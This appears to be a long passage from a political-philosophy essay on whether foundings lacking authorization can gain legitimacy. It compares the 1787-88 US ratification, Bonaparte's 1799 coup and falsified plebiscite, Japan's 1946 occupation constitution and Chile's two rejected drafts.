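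The 1790 census gives a rough upper limit on the number of voters. It counted nearly four million people, about 700,000 of them enslaved. That leaves a little over three million free people, about half of them male. If half of those males were children, there were somewhat under 800,000 free men, or about a fifth of the population. Some were too poor to qualify and others stayed at home, so the share who voted must have been well below a fifth. It may have been close to a tenth, a level Hume thought Athens had never reached.

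Almost nobody else had a vote. Enslaved people made up 18 percent of the country and 39 percent of Virginia, the largest slaveholding state. New Jersey's constitution let unmarried women and widows vote if they had enough property, but elsewhere women could not vote for delegates. Many poor men failed the property or tax qualifications. Native nations had their own governments and might not have wanted a vote in another, but they had no part in a decision that changed the power they would face. Klarman reports that Georgia is thought to have ratified quickly because it wanted federal troops for its conflicts with Native Americans. Some westerners supported the Constitution because a stronger army would control the tribes and raise the value of their land.

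The Constitution also gave slaveholding states more power by counting enslaved people whom those states had excluded. Zurn describes how three fifths of a state's slaves counted toward its seats in the House of Representatives and its votes for president. The Constitution also required free states to return people who had escaped from slavery, and it barred Congress from ending the import of slaves before 1808.

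### Why the number of participants matters

Suppose the 55 delegates had hired an army, announced that the Constitution was in force and jailed anyone who objected. They would have been no less authorized than they were in fact, but this founding seems less legitimate than the real one, and not only because people might have suffered or died. The voters of Massachusetts would also have lost the chance to send somebody to Boston to argue about how they would be ruled.

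One reply appeals to inclusiveness: a founding becomes more legitimate as a larger share of the people who will live under it get a real say. Kalyvas, in *Constituent Power*, holds that a democratic constitution's legitimacy depends on how inclusive, free and equal participation was in making it. If a group founds an order and shuts out everyone else who will have to live under it, he calls this usurpation. (He uses the word more broadly than Buchanan, since a founder could shut everyone out without displacing a legitimate ruler.) Kalyvas borrows a test from the political scientist Carl Friedrich, who thought that a genuine constitutional decision needs the participation of some of the governed as well as those who govern. Under this test, a decision made without that participation is a coup.

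Philadelphia passes this test. The ten conventions whose votes are given above cast 1,207 votes, and most of the delegates had no part in drafting the text. But a dictator who asked a hundred grateful subjects for their opinion would also pass, because "some" is a very low bar. Philadelphia has more in its favour because the people consulted could stop the plan and the drafters needed their cooperation. The convention commanded no troops. It needed legislatures to call elections, printers to publish the text, and delegates to ride to Poughkeepsie or Richmond and vote for it, and any of them might have declined.

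A defender of the levelling inference may say that a partial say is still not authorization. Zurn answers that the regress looks fatal only if legitimacy is a threshold, because then somebody must already have reached it before anybody else can. He proposes treating legitimacy as an ideal that governments approach without fully meeting it. We judge honesty this way. Nobody has been perfectly honest, but some people are more honest than others, and a person can become more honest without permission from somebody who is already honest.

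If Zurn is right that legitimacy comes in degrees, the third premise of the levelling inference is false even for the right to rule alone. If legitimacy is all or nothing, the delegates still took less from people by asking them than they would have by ignoring them.

### People who lived under it without a say

The strongest objection to this reply concerns people who had no vote. An enslaved woman in Virginia in 1788 had to live under the new Constitution, and it would be strange to tell her that she had more reason to obey it because 168 men had debated it for weeks in Richmond. None of them represented her, and many of them owned slaves.

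Nyberg makes this point against Richard Markovits, a law professor who thinks that ratification committed the country to a liberal conception of justice. Markovits calls the Constitution a widely accepted reform, but Nyberg replies that women, Native Americans, the poor and the enslaved could hardly have been part of the consensus. Klarman, who later titled his own history of the founding *The Framers' Coup*, says that the usual exclusions disqualified most Americans. He also says the process was undemocratic even by the standards of the time, at least in New England, where town meetings were used to deciding such questions directly. Randy Barnett, a libertarian legal scholar, rejects any appeal to numbers, arguing that rule by a majority or a supermajority cannot solve the problem of constitutional legitimacy because such rule is itself what needs justifying.

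The objection refutes one version of the reply, which holds that taking part lets the participants bind other people. Nine neighbours cannot sell the tenth one's car by holding a vote. Simmons would agree, since on his account an order that many people agreed to still has no right over anyone who did not.

The convention also shows that a bigger electorate isn't always better for those outside it. The slaveholding states used their votes at Philadelphia to get protection for slavery. A private founder who consulted nobody but hated slavery might have treated the enslaved woman far better. So inclusiveness has to depend on who was missing and whether the people present were bargaining over the lives of those who weren't, as well as on how many took part.

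We can still compare foundings by how many people they exclude. Shutting people out of a decision about how they will be ruled wrongs each of them, so a founding that shuts out four fifths of the people wrongs fewer people in this way than one that shuts out everybody. The Virginian woman gains nothing from this, and nobody should ask her to be grateful. But her complaint doesn't support the idea that all foundings are equal. She objects that Philadelphia was too much like a private decision, which makes sense only if a less private one would have been better.

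### Article V and the later amendments

A defender of the founders might answer that the Constitution later let in people it had left out. Zurn lists the Thirteenth, Fourteenth and Fifteenth Amendments (1865–70), which ended slavery and brought in former slaves, and the Nineteenth (1920), which gave women the vote. He also cites the Twenty-fourth (1964) for men without property. Nyberg likewise allows that an order that began undemocratically can become democratically legitimate if it gives living people a way to remake it.

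Article V sets out how to amend the Constitution. Congress can propose an amendment by a two-thirds vote of both houses, and it must call a convention to propose amendments if two thirds of the state legislatures ask for one. Three quarters of the states must then ratify, so with fifty states, any thirteen can block a change. Article V also bars depriving a state of its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, and until 1808 it ruled out any amendment to let Congress stop the slave trade.

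Nyberg argues that this closed off the people's power to remake their government. No convention has ever met under Article V. Since Andrew Jackson's time, reformers had wanted voters to elect senators, but the Seventeenth Amendment came only in 1913, after at least nineteen state legislatures had asked for a convention and frightened Congress into acting. A resident of Wyoming has 68 times as much Senate representation as a resident of California. Sanford Levinson, Nyberg's teacher, contrasts the "crabbed form of popular sovereignty" in the national Constitution with the initiatives and referendums that many states allow. Elsewhere he calls Article V one of the bars of a constitutional iron cage.

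Nyberg's criticism seems right about how hard amendment is today but too harsh about 1787. Under the Articles any one of the thirteen states could block a change, while under Article V four were needed to block one. The founders made their order easier to reverse than the one it replaced, though they could have made it much easier. Nyberg prefers a system in which perhaps 15 or 20 percent of voters can demand a constituent assembly and the people then vote on whether to hold one, and gives Bolivia, Ecuador and Venezuela as examples. The Venezuelan example is awkward, since Verdugo found that Hugo Chávez drew on the idea of the people's constituent power for his own project.

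The amendments after the Civil War are a harder test, because Article V did not produce them in the ordinary way. Congress refused to seat the southern states' representatives until those states had ratified the Fourteenth Amendment. Ackerman argues that the Thirteenth and Fourteenth were both, strictly speaking, illegal, though Akhil Amar, another constitutional scholar, disagrees. If Ackerman is right, the people the founders had left out were included through something close to a second founding, after a war that killed hundreds of thousands. The founders deserve little credit for that, because their amendment rule had let the slaveholding states block any peaceful abolition for as long as they liked.

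The amendments also came too late to make amends to most of the people excluded in 1788. Almost everyone enslaved then had died by 1865. The amendments can still improve the position of people alive now. A woman voting in Ohio today has a say in a government that was founded almost entirely without asking women, and its claim to authority over her is much better than its claim over her ancestors was. Even so, its basic terms were set before she had a say, and thirteen states can block any amendment to them.

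### Whether participation changes the result

So far the argument has treated a say as something people are owed. A say would also matter if wider participation produced better constitutions, or ones that people accepted more readily. Ratification in two states allows a small comparison. The Massachusetts convention debated the text paragraph by paragraph for four weeks, and opponents accepted defeat more easily because they felt they had been given a fair hearing. In Pennsylvania, supporters had used force to get a quorum, and Maier thinks their tactics backfired by making people more suspicious.

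Two states are little evidence, and other factors helped the Constitution gain acceptance everywhere. Within a few years the country had largely accepted it. New York, whose convention had opened with a large majority against it, elected Federalists to both its Senate seats and four of its six House seats. Klarman mentions the booming economy and lighter taxes among the likely reasons. But the evidence of acceptance comes mostly from elections in which the excluded could not vote.

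In *When Talk Trumps Text* (2015), the political scientists Todd Eisenstadt, Carl LeVan and Tofigh Maboudi studied the new constitutions that countries adopted between 1974 and 2011. They rated how much ordinary citizens took part in drafting, debating and ratifying each one, and tested whether the country was more democratic afterwards. Wider participation went with more democracy, and participation in drafting mattered much more than participation in ratification. They warn reformers that a referendum at the end is unlikely to make up for leaving the public out at the beginning.

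Philadelphia followed the order they advise against, with a secret draft and then a public vote. But a study of this kind can't easily show whether public participation in drafting makes a country more democratic. A government that invites citizens to help write a constitution may already be more willing than others to share power, and would perhaps have become more democratic whatever the drafting process.

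Alexander Hudson is more doubtful in *The Veil of Participation* (2021). He compared what the public asked for with the final constitutional texts in Brazil, South Africa and Iceland, and concluded that participation usually changes little. He thinks political parties are the main reason. Strong parties have already settled what they want and can ignore outside suggestions, while weak ones are more open to them.

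Both findings could be true, since Hudson looked at the wording of constitutions and Eisenstadt and his colleagues looked at how democratic countries became. People who take part in making a constitution may defend it later even if none of their suggestions were adopted. Hudson's theory may also help explain why the public had some influence in 1788. There were no organized national parties to keep politicians to a common position, and a candidate as committed as Madison changed his mind about a bill of rights when he needed his neighbours' votes.

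## France, 1799–1800: a small group, wavering soldiers and a falsified vote

In 1799 France was a republic with five Directors as its executive and two elected chambers, the Council of Elders and the Council of Five Hundred. Voters had approved its constitution four years earlier. Sieyès, the theorist of constituent power, was one of the Directors and now wanted a stronger executive than the constitution allowed. He did not expect to get one lawfully, so he looked for a "sword", a general who would supply the force and leave the politics to him. His first choice, General Joubert, died in battle in August. Sieyès then turned to Napoleon Bonaparte, who reached Paris in October.

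Few famous foundings come closer than France's in 1799 to a seizure of power by a handful of people. Only five men knew the whole plan: Bonaparte, Sieyès, his fellow Director Roger Ducos, the diplomat Talleyrand, and Joseph Fouché, who ran the police.

### Two days in November

On 9 November, or 18 Brumaire in the revolutionary calendar, the plotters called the Elders to an early meeting and held back the summonses of members likely to object. Sieyès warned of a plot by the Jacobins, the radical republicans who had done well in that spring's elections. The Elders voted to move both councils to the palace of Saint-Cloud, outside Paris, and gave Bonaparte command of the troops in the area. The constitution did let the Elders move the legislature. *Le dix-huit Brumaire*, by Lombard de Langres, reprints the proclamation in which Bonaparte cited the relevant articles to his soldiers by number.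 Meanwhile Sieyès and Ducos resigned as Directors, Talleyrand pressed a third into resigning, and Bonaparte put the other two under house arrest.

The next day about 6,000 soldiers surrounded the palace. Many of the Five Hundred suspected what was happening and insisted that each member swear loyalty to the constitution in turn. Bonaparte made a rambling speech to the Elders, who asked him for proof of the Jacobin plot. He then walked in on the Five Hundred, who shouted "down with the dictator". Some wanted to declare him an outlaw, others tried to seize him, and his officers had to get him out of the room.

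Napoleon's brother Lucien, who was president of the Five Hundred that month, went outside and told the guards that deputies had attacked the general. The guards' job was to protect the legislature, and they hesitated before they went in and cleared the hall.

Lucien and two secretaries signed the official minutes, in which they called the hostile deputies "assassins" armed with pistols and daggers. They wrote that the grenadiers trembled with indignation, and left out the soldiers' hesitation. They also recorded that Lucien had laid his toga and sash on the desk and given up his office before he left the hall. If so, he was no longer president when he spoke to the guards, who had good reason to think he still was.

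That night Lucien gathered enough stragglers from the two councils to abolish the Directory and appoint Bonaparte, Sieyès and Ducos as provisional consuls. In one of their first resolutions, the remaining deputies thanked the troops and listed the regiments by number.

### Soldiers who could refuse

The plotters had the chief of police, the president of the lower house and the most popular general in France on their side, but they nearly failed because the guards outside the chamber wavered. If those guards had sided with the deputies, Bonaparte might well have been arrested that day.

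The risk of refusal shaped the whole plan. Boulay, a deputy who spoke for the winners that night, admitted that they had arranged the movement in advance and had hoped to succeed by "constitutional and moral" force alone. They needed a decree from the Elders, a story about a plot and someone with an official title to give the order. A founder who needs other people's help has to give them reasons. The only ones that would work in 1799 were that the constitution allowed the move and that the republic was in danger, so he had to claim to defend the order he was overthrowing.

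But the guards, who could have refused, did not stop the coup. They had heard only one side, from a man they had reason to trust, and he deceived them. Soldiers can check a founder only to the extent that they know what he is asking them to do.

General Malet, a republican opponent of Napoleon, showed in 1812 how easily a forger could exploit this. Velley (2019), in *Une constitution trop « vivante »*, describes how Malet forged a decree announcing that Napoleon had died in Russia and used it to get officers in Paris to lock up the minister of police. He got that far because soldiers obeyed him, but his plot collapsed within hours, when he tried to take over the city's garrison and an officer there recognized the papers as fakes. If the guards at Saint-Cloud had been machines that answered to Bonaparte, Lucien would not have needed to win them over with a speech.

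### A constitution in force before the result

The law passed that night created two commissions of 25 members each, drawn from the old councils. According to Velley, they were to prepare changes to the "organic" provisions of the constitution that experience had shown to be faulty. Instead, they wrote a new constitution, much as the delegates at Philadelphia had done.

The Philadelphia delegates had to wait for state conventions that could reject their constitution. The French constitution, dated 13 December 1799, provided for its own submission to the people, but the commissions put it into force on 24 December without waiting for the result, and the new consuls took office a day later. They had been in power for six weeks when the government announced the result of the vote on 7 February 1800.

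One of the articles they voted on named Bonaparte as First Consul. Another restored the vote to men without property, but the new system left them little to decide. About six million citizens were to choose a tenth of their number, that group would choose a tenth of its members, and a third round would leave a national list of some 6,000 names. The Senate then picked the legislature from this list. Sieyès, Ducos and the two lesser consuls picked a majority of the Senate, which chose its remaining members.

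The constitution had no procedure for amendment. Velley thinks this was partly because the complicated rules in earlier constitutions had encouraged coups, and partly because Bonaparte did not want to be constrained. The Senate, whose job was to preserve the constitution, rewrote it for him. In January 1801 it approved the deportation without trial of about a hundred Jacobins for a bomb attack that royalists had carried out. In 1802 it replaced most of the constitution with 86 new articles, after a plebiscite that had asked only whether Bonaparte should be consul for life. It made him emperor in 1804. Bonaparte could therefore change the constitution very easily, while his subjects had almost no way to change it. The Senate deposed him in 1814, at the urging of Talleyrand and of the foreign powers that had defeated him.

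### The count

The vote on the constitution was not secret. The historian Frédéric Bluche explains, in a chapter on the website 1851.fr (2024), that voters signed open registers in town halls, notaries' offices and local courts. A man who voted no had to sign a book that officials would later read.

The government announced 3,011,007 votes for the constitution and 1,562 against. Lucien Bonaparte, by then minister of the interior, was responsible for the count.

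In 1972 the historian Claude Langlois published an archival study whose title calls the announcement of the result a coup d'état in its own right. He found only about 1,550,000 genuine yes votes. Historians estimate that Lucien's ministry invented around 900,000 more. It also credited the army with roughly half a million votes for which there were no valid ballots. These rounded figures add up to 2.95 million, close to the official total, so a little under half of the announced yes votes were false.

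The official total implied that nearly half of an electorate of about six and a half million men had voted. The real turnout was about a quarter. An honest count would have given Bonaparte fewer yes votes than the revolutionaries' democratic constitution of 1793, which received about 1.85 million in a popular vote but was never brought into force.

The yes side would have won by about a thousand to one without Lucien's falsification, but that ratio isn't a very credible measure of opinion either. Napoleon held four plebiscites with open registers, and by Bluche's figures none of them produced more than about 8,300 no votes. When his nephew Louis-Napoleon staged a coup in December 1851, he first decreed the same method, but switched to a secret ballot within two days because advisers warned that the pressure on voters was too obvious. More than 640,000 people voted no, even though a third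 of the country was under a state of siege and most of the opposition press was gone. France had changed a great deal in the meantime, but probably not enough to explain more than seventy times as many no votes.

### Acceptance that the founder measures himself

We can learn about public opinion from a vote count only if a different opinion would have led to a different count. If a teacher gives every pupil an A, some may deserve it, but nobody can tell from the grades which ones.

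In 1800 the founders controlled nearly everything that could have changed the count, so they would have announced a triumph whatever people thought. Lucien's ministry added up the registers. Fouché, one of the five original planners, kept the police ministry under the new consuls, according to Thiers's *Histoire du Consulat et de l'Empire*. On the night of the coup, the police ministry told the public that an assassin had nearly killed Bonaparte at Saint-Cloud. According to *La France sous le Consulat*, an older popular history, the consuls banned plays about current events, and they ordered some of their opponents deported or interned, then put them under police surveillance.

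This doesn't prove the French opposed the new regime. Many were probably glad to see the Directory go. Few people defended the 1795 constitution after the coup, according to an *Introduction* (2004) in *Annales historiques de la Révolution française*. One committed democrat, Victor Bach, killed himself in distress, while a moderate legislator close to Sieyès had reportedly died of joy a few weeks earlier on hearing of Bonaparte's return to France. Support may well have grown by 1802, when the official yes vote on the consulship for life reached 3.65 million. The falsification means we can't tell how much, and a founder who falsifies the evidence of acceptance has no right to rely on it afterwards.

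Better evidence comes from moments when the founder was not in a position to manage the answer. In 1804 voters had approved, by another huge official margin, the hereditary right of Napoleon's family to the throne. During the few hours in 1812 when officials in Paris believed Malet's story that the emperor was dead, Velley writes, nobody thought of Napoleon's son, who was the lawful heir. Whatever those millions of signatures meant, they had not made people loyal to the order of succession. (Japan after 1946 offers a fuller test, because people there could organize against the constitution.)

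Louis-Napoleon made the boldest appeal to later acceptance when he said, after his plebiscite, that more than seven million votes had just "absolved" him. He may have had real support. The novelist George Sand wrote to the Italian republican Mazzini that there had been excessive terror and slander, but that the people would have voted the same way without them. Bluche also thinks that a very large majority backed the coup. Even so, "absolved" is the wrong word, because a majority can agree to be ruled by someone from now on, which counts for something, but it cannot forgive him on behalf of the people who voted no.

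### Lucien's argument, and the Civil Code

Lucien made an early version of the levelling inference to the deputies at Saint-Cloud. When his opponents complained of broken oaths, he replied that every party had already violated the constitution in turn and that it had become a weapon for whichever faction held it.

Lucien had a point. The Directory had used troops in 1797 to expel royalist deputies after an election went against it, and Velley counts three coups that "rectified" election results under the 1795 constitution. Buchanan's condition against usurpation protects only legitimate rulers, and the Directory's legitimacy is doubtful. Bonaparte's coup was therefore less bad than overthrowing a healthy democracy. But Lucien's argument supports repairing the elections, whereas his brother's constitution made them nearly meaningless. People whose votes have been tampered with have a complaint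 against the tamperer, but that doesn't permit anyone else to take away what remains of their vote.

The comparison with Philadelphia is also fairly one-sided. The French could claim a wider electorate, since no property rule excluded poor men, but it could not stop a constitution already in force. American voters had a real say, so Philadelphia does better on all four measures and ranks higher however they are weighted.

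A leveller might answer that the falsified vote and the cleared parliament did not matter, because the French kept what Bonaparte made. *Le Consulat de Bonaparte* (Belissa and Bosc, 2021) lists the institutions that his government created or remodelled between 1799 and 1804, among them the Civil Code, the prefects who represent the state in each region, the Council of State, the lycées and the Bank of France. All of them still exist in some form. If institutions with such origins can last for two centuries, perhaps origins count for nothing and people should judge a founder by his results.

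But keeping a founder's institutions is different from approving of the founding. A firm can be right to sack a dishonest director and still keep the accounting system he installed, because it works and would be expensive to replace. The French state treats Bonaparte in roughly this way. Belissa and Bosc point out that it has briefly celebrated several of his institutions but has not commemorated the Consulate itself, and that French republicans have defined their tradition partly by opposition to the coups of 1799 and 1851. When the Civil Code turned 200 in 2004, the culture minister Jean-Jacques Aillagon said that the Republic did not commemorate "the autocratic aspects of an abolished regime".

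The survival of the institutions is also weak evidence that the coup was needed to create them. Belissa and Bosc describe a long line of historians who stress how much the Consulate continued from the Directory, and the Consulate's first measures followed the Directory's programme. France might have got a civil code without the coup.

The Civil Code of 1804 made women legally inferior to men, and employees to their employers. Later French legislatures gave wives equal rights and kept much of the law on property without having to decide whether Bonaparte had been entitled to rule.

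## Japan, 1946–47: a constitution written by an occupier and later accepted

The Americans who wrote Japan's constitution in 1946 gave up control of most of the country six years later, so the Japanese have had decades to replace the document. Bonaparte, by contrast, stayed in power after his coup, and his brother's ministry counted the votes on his constitution.

Japan surrendered in August 1945, and General Douglas MacArthur ran the occupation as Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, working through the existing Japanese government. In the Potsdam Declaration the Allies had promised to leave once Japan had a peaceful and responsible government, established by "the freely expressed will of the Japanese people". They also wanted to ensure that the system of government changed. American planners saw that these aims might conflict. The State-War-Navy Coordinating Committee's top-secret paper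 *Reform of the Japanese Governmental System* (1946) listed the reforms MacArthur should seek, such as a government answerable to voters, but advised him to order them only as a last resort, because the Japanese would be less likely to support changes they knew the Allies had imposed.

### A week in February

A cabinet committee under the minister Joji Matsumoto had been preparing modest revisions to the 1889 constitution. On 1 February 1946 the newspaper *Mainichi Shimbun* attacked the committee's draft as too conservative. The National Diet Library's *Formulation of the GHQ Draft and Response of the Japanese Government* explains that MacArthur also had a reason to hurry, because the Far Eastern Commission, on which the other Allied powers sat, would begin work on 26 February and limit his authority over constitutional reform. Courtney Whitney, who headed the Government Section at MacArthur's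 headquarters, advised him that he was free to act until the commission settled its policy.

On 4 February Whitney ordered his staff to write a constitution in secret. According to the National Diet Library's *GHQ Original Draft*, eight committees each took a subject, such as the legislature, and a steering committee edited their work into 92 articles. MacArthur received the draft on the evening of 10 February. He approved most of it, but the National Diet Library's *GHQ Draft, February 13, 1946* records that he made the staff remove a rule barring later amendments from limiting the freedoms the draft guaranteed. The staff finished on 12 February. Meanwhile Matsumoto had submitted his own proposal at the Americans' request, without knowing they were writing another.

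Whitney took the American draft to Matsumoto and the foreign minister, Shigeru Yoshida, the next morning. Three of his officers wrote an account of the meeting, the National Diet Library's *Record of Events on 13 February 1946*. Whitney called Matsumoto's proposal "wholly unacceptable", handed over fifteen copies of the American one, and went out to the garden while the ministers read it. Six months after the bombing of Hiroshima, he told Yoshida's assistant, who had joined him there, "We are out here enjoying the warmth of atomic energy."

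Whitney told the ministers that MacArthur did not require them to adopt the draft, but would put its principles to the people himself if they declined. Whitney said that other countries wanted to investigate the Emperor as a war criminal, and that accepting the draft would make him "practically unassailable". He also told them that acceptance was their "only hope of survival", apparently meaning their political survival. The cabinet gave in on 22 February.

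### What the Japanese changed

Matsumoto objected at the meeting that the Americans had provided for only one legislative chamber, which might swing from one extreme to the other whenever power changed parties. Whitney was willing to discuss this because it did not affect the basic principles, and Japan kept two chambers. Officials then wrote a Japanese version and took it to MacArthur's headquarters on the morning of 4 March. One of them, Tatsuo Sato, worked through the night with the Americans, and they finished the text the following afternoon.

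The cabinet published an outline of the constitution on 6 March as its own proposal. The Far Eastern Commission could see that the occupiers had written it. It asked MacArthur to postpone the general election set for 10 April because the Japanese would have little time to consider the text, but he refused.

Women voted in a general election for the first time that April. But Okinawa, under separate American rule, elected nobody, and Koreans and Taiwanese living in Japan had lost the vote a few months earlier. The new Diet, Japan's parliament, worked on the bill from June to October. According to the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet*, the lower house added a paragraph on the right to life and articles on compensation for people wronged by the state, and required the prime minister to be a member of the Diet. It also inserted the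 phrase "in order to accomplish the aim of the preceding paragraph" into Article 9, under which Japan renounces war and promises never to maintain armed forces. Supporters of rearmament later argued from this phrase that the ban did not cover forces kept for self-defence.

Some of the changes made in the Diet came from the Allies. The National Diet Library's *Part 4 Deliberations in the Imperial Diet* traces the clauses on popular sovereignty, universal suffrage and civilian ministers to the Far Eastern Commission, whose views MacArthur's headquarters passed on to the government. The lower house approved the bill by 421 votes to 8 in August, and five members voted against the final version in October.

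Before the Diet met, the bill went to the Privy Council, which advised the Emperor. The constitutional scholar Tatsukichi Minobe was the only member to oppose it. *The Constitution Must Be Defended* (Sasaki 2018) recounts his objection that the occupiers and the government had prepared a text in the name of the people while giving the people little power over it. Sieyès had faced the same difficulty in 1789, but he at least belonged to the nation he claimed to speak for.

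### Whether the Americans imposed it

Law (2013) argues in *The Myth of the Imposed Constitution* that MacArthur imposed the constitution on Japan's leaders, not on its people. The leaders opposed serious change, but the public wanted it and had lost faith in them. On this view, MacArthur used his control of the agenda to bypass the elite and offer a text that most people liked, with a purely symbolic Emperor, a stronger Diet and better protection for individual rights. Matsumoto's draft included none of these reforms.

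Defenders of the constitution often cite a *Mainichi* poll of May 1946, in which 85 percent supported the new position of the Emperor and 70 percent thought it necessary to renounce war. *Constitutional Stability in Japan Not Due to Popular Approval* (Yokodaido 2019) reports a serious problem with the poll that the political scientist Shirō Sakaiya pointed out. Of the 2,000 respondents, 39 percent were university graduates, 13 percent were women and 6 percent were farmers. The poll shows that educated men liked the draft, but it shows little about opinion in the countryside. Law cites other polls, and may well be right that the public wanted more reform than the cabinet did, but "widespread popular support" is difficult to establish from this one.

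The events of February support the critics who call the constitution imposed. Hook and McCormack, in *Parchment Politics*, describe its key principles as dictates that MacArthur's headquarters presented in a "virtual ultimatum". Law himself accepts that the government was never free to reject the basic principles. Yoshio Ōishi, a law professor at Kyoto, complained that the Americans had ignored Japan's history and stripped the Emperor of all authority. He predicted that a law at odds with national sentiment would never earn the people's "spirit of obedience". That prediction has held up badly so far, since the public came to accept the constitution.

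Law replies that all constitution-making involves some coercion, and that "imposed" and "unimposed" are a false dichotomy. Sasaki admits that Japan's constitution had undemocratic origins but says the French and American ones did too, because a small elite always acts in the name of a people that does not exist yet. They are right that no founding is free of imposition, but it doesn't follow that Japan's was as free of it as the American one. The Massachusetts convention would have rejected the Constitution in 1788 if ten delegates had changed their minds, whereas Yoshida could not have kept the principles out of Japan's constitution by changing his mind.

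### Eighty years without an amendment

The Allies did give the Japanese a chance to reconsider the constitution. In October 1946 the Far Eastern Commission decided that the Commission and the Diet should review the constitution between one and two years after it took effect. MacArthur (1947) told Yoshida, by then prime minister, of this decision in *Letter from Douglas MacArthur to Prime Minister dated 3 January 1947*, adding that the Allies might require a referendum so that nobody could doubt that the constitution expressed the "free and considered will" of the Japanese. Yoshida replied that he had "carefully noted the contents". The public learned of the policy only in March 1948, according to the National Diet Library's *Documents with Commentaries Part 5 Enactment of the Constitution of Japan*.

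The review led to no amendment. Law writes in *Three Popular Misconceptions About the Japanese Constitution* that the Japanese government rejected a referendum, and that Yoshida thought one pointless because public opinion was "diametrically opposed" to revision. If he was right, a vote would have been an easy way to end the argument about imposition.

The occupation ended in April 1952. Under Article 96, an amendment needs the support of two thirds of all the members of each house of the Diet, then a majority in a referendum. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has wanted to revise the constitution since the party's foundation in 1955 and has governed for nearly all the time since, but the constitution has never been amended. Yokodaido cites research that puts the average life of a constitution at 17 years, and says that those written under foreign occupation generally do not last long.

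In late 2026 the LDP is again trying to amend the constitution. Sanae Takaichi, the prime minister, wants a proposal "in sight" by early 2027, as Japan Today's *Path to amendment uncertain 80 years after promulgation of Japan Constitution* (2026) reported in November. Her party would broadly keep the wording of Article 9 and add a clause recognizing the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military since 1954. According to Report's *Japan's coalition opens talks on constitutional status of armed forces* (2026), the LDP's coalition partner would rather delete the paragraph that bans armed forces. The coalition has two thirds of the lower house, but *Japan Constitution at Critical Juncture 80 Years On* (2026) notes that it lacks even a majority in the upper house. Sakaiya (2026), in *Rethinking Japan’s Constitution for a New Era*, finds that voters broadly support the country's defence buildup but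 don't share the ruling party's view that Article 9 needs amending.

### Authority gained afterwards

Sasaki thinks both sides spend too much time on 1946. He would rather ask what the Japanese have done with the constitution since. Article 13, for example, protects the right to pursue happiness in very general words, and people have relied on it in disputes its drafters never thought about. One could adapt his argument to answer the levelling inference by saying that an order that began without authority can gain it when the people living under it use, defend and keep it. If that is true, the third premise is false, because what happens after a founding affects how legitimate the order is.

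Courts treat a contract signed under threat in much the same way. The victim can cancel it when the threat is over, but if she knows this and keeps using the contract for years, it binds her like any other.

The obvious objection is that people may keep a government or constitution out of fear, habit or the lack of a better alternative. Hume's usurper used garrisons to keep the people quiet for ten years, but he did not have their consent. Yokodaido makes a milder version of the point about Japan. He attributes the constitution's long life to party politics, vague wording, cautious judges and governments that reinterpret the text instead of amending it. He thinks this has weakened the constitution's hold on people, many of whom treat it as unamendable or irrelevant. Law also describes "zombie" provisions, which officials formally respect but which no longer have any effect.

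Each bad reason suggests something to check. If people obeyed out of fear, they would probably drop the order once the force behind it had withdrawn. If they had no alternative, then they could not have refused. Habit is harder to detect, but people are less likely to keep an order out of mere habit if opponents can organize against it and if they can get information that the rulers do not control. So there are four tests of whether acceptance counts:

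1. People could have refused the order at a bearable cost.
2. They had information that the rulers did not control.
3. They kept the order after the force behind it withdrew.
4. They could organize against it.

### Japan and the four tests

In 1946 Japan failed all four, or came close. The government could not refuse, and Sasaki notes that the Diet was one of the institutions through which the Americans ruled. Occupation censors stopped newspapers from discussing the Americans' part in writing the constitution, and censorship continued until 1949. Diet members really cast the 421 to 8 vote, so it is better evidence than Bonaparte's falsified totals, but it can't show that they would have chosen this constitution for themselves.

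The test of information is the next easiest to judge. Once censorship ended, the Japanese learned in detail who had written their constitution. A government commission investigated its origins between 1957 and 1964, and the LDP has reminded voters of them ever since. The American planners had expected the reforms to lose much of their support if people knew they had been imposed. The constitution may have lost some support, but its opponents, who have every reason to publicize its origins, have not won a single amendment.

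The American withdrawal was incomplete, since troops stayed in Japan under a security treaty after 1952. Okinawa remained under American rule until 1972, so Okinawans' acceptance can count only from then. But the troops weren't there to protect Article 9. After the Korean War began, the United States wanted Japan to rearm, and in 1953 Vice President Richard Nixon said in Tokyo that disarming it had been a mistake. Fear of the United States can therefore hardly explain why the Japanese kept the clause.

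Opponents have certainly been able to organize. They have included several prime ministers. Nippon Kaigi, a nationalist association close to the LDP, has campaigned to collect ten million signatures for revision. People can also organize against the revisers. In 1960 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi, who wanted a new constitution, forced through a revised security treaty with the United States. Mass protests drove him from office, and the constitution stayed as it was. In November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling LDP push to accelerate constitutional revision debate draws opposition* (2026), about 14,000 people gathered outside the Diet to defend it. (Xinhua is a Chinese state agency, and China has its own reasons to want Japan's armed forces kept small.)

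The remaining test is refusal, and eighty years without an amendment is weaker evidence on this than it might seem. A little over a third of either house can block an amendment, so the text could survive even if most people disliked it. Yokodaido doubts that the procedure explains everything, because several countries with similarly strict rules amend their constitutions often. He also says there has always been a majority for revision, while Law finds no reliable sign of one. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the wording of the polls. For decades pollsters have asked whether the constitution needs revising without naming a provision, so someone who wants a new right to privacy and someone who wants an army can both say yes. Law puts support for revising Article 9 itself at between a quarter and a third.

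Japan has never held a referendum on its constitution or any part of it. The LDP lawmaker Tsuneo Kitamura, arguing for revision, called this "extremely abnormal" in a Diet commission in November 2026. He has a point, and supporters of the constitution ought to welcome it. If the LDP put its amendment to a vote and lost, the result would be better evidence of free acceptance than any Japan has so far.

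### Chile says no twice

When Chilean voters had a real option to refuse a proposed constitution, they used it twice. General Pinochet's regime wrote Chile's constitution and had it approved in 1980 in a plebiscite held without an electoral roll. After mass protests in 2019, 78 percent of those who voted in an October 2020 referendum wanted a new one. An elected convention, with nearly equal numbers of men and women and seats reserved for indigenous peoples, wrote a left-leaning draft, which about 62 percent of voters rejected on 4 September 2022. A second body, controlled by the right, wrote another draft, and about 56 percent of voters rejected it on 17 December 2023.

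People could vote no without having to be brave, and the drafters accepted their defeats. The country carried on under the old constitution, which earlier governments had amended many times. If either draft had passed, its supporters could have pointed to the vote as real acceptance, because voters had a practical way to stop it. It also seems that an inclusive drafting process does not guarantee that people will like the draft it produces.

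But the Chilean votes also make it harder to draw conclusions from the fact that Japan has kept its constitution. Chile still has Pinochet's constitution, which 78 percent voted to replace, because voters liked the two alternatives less. Keeping a constitution is therefore weak evidence of approval on its own, and much depends on what the alternatives were. In Japan the alternative has mostly been whatever the LDP wanted, and rejecting that isn't quite the same as approving of what MacArthur's staff wrote.

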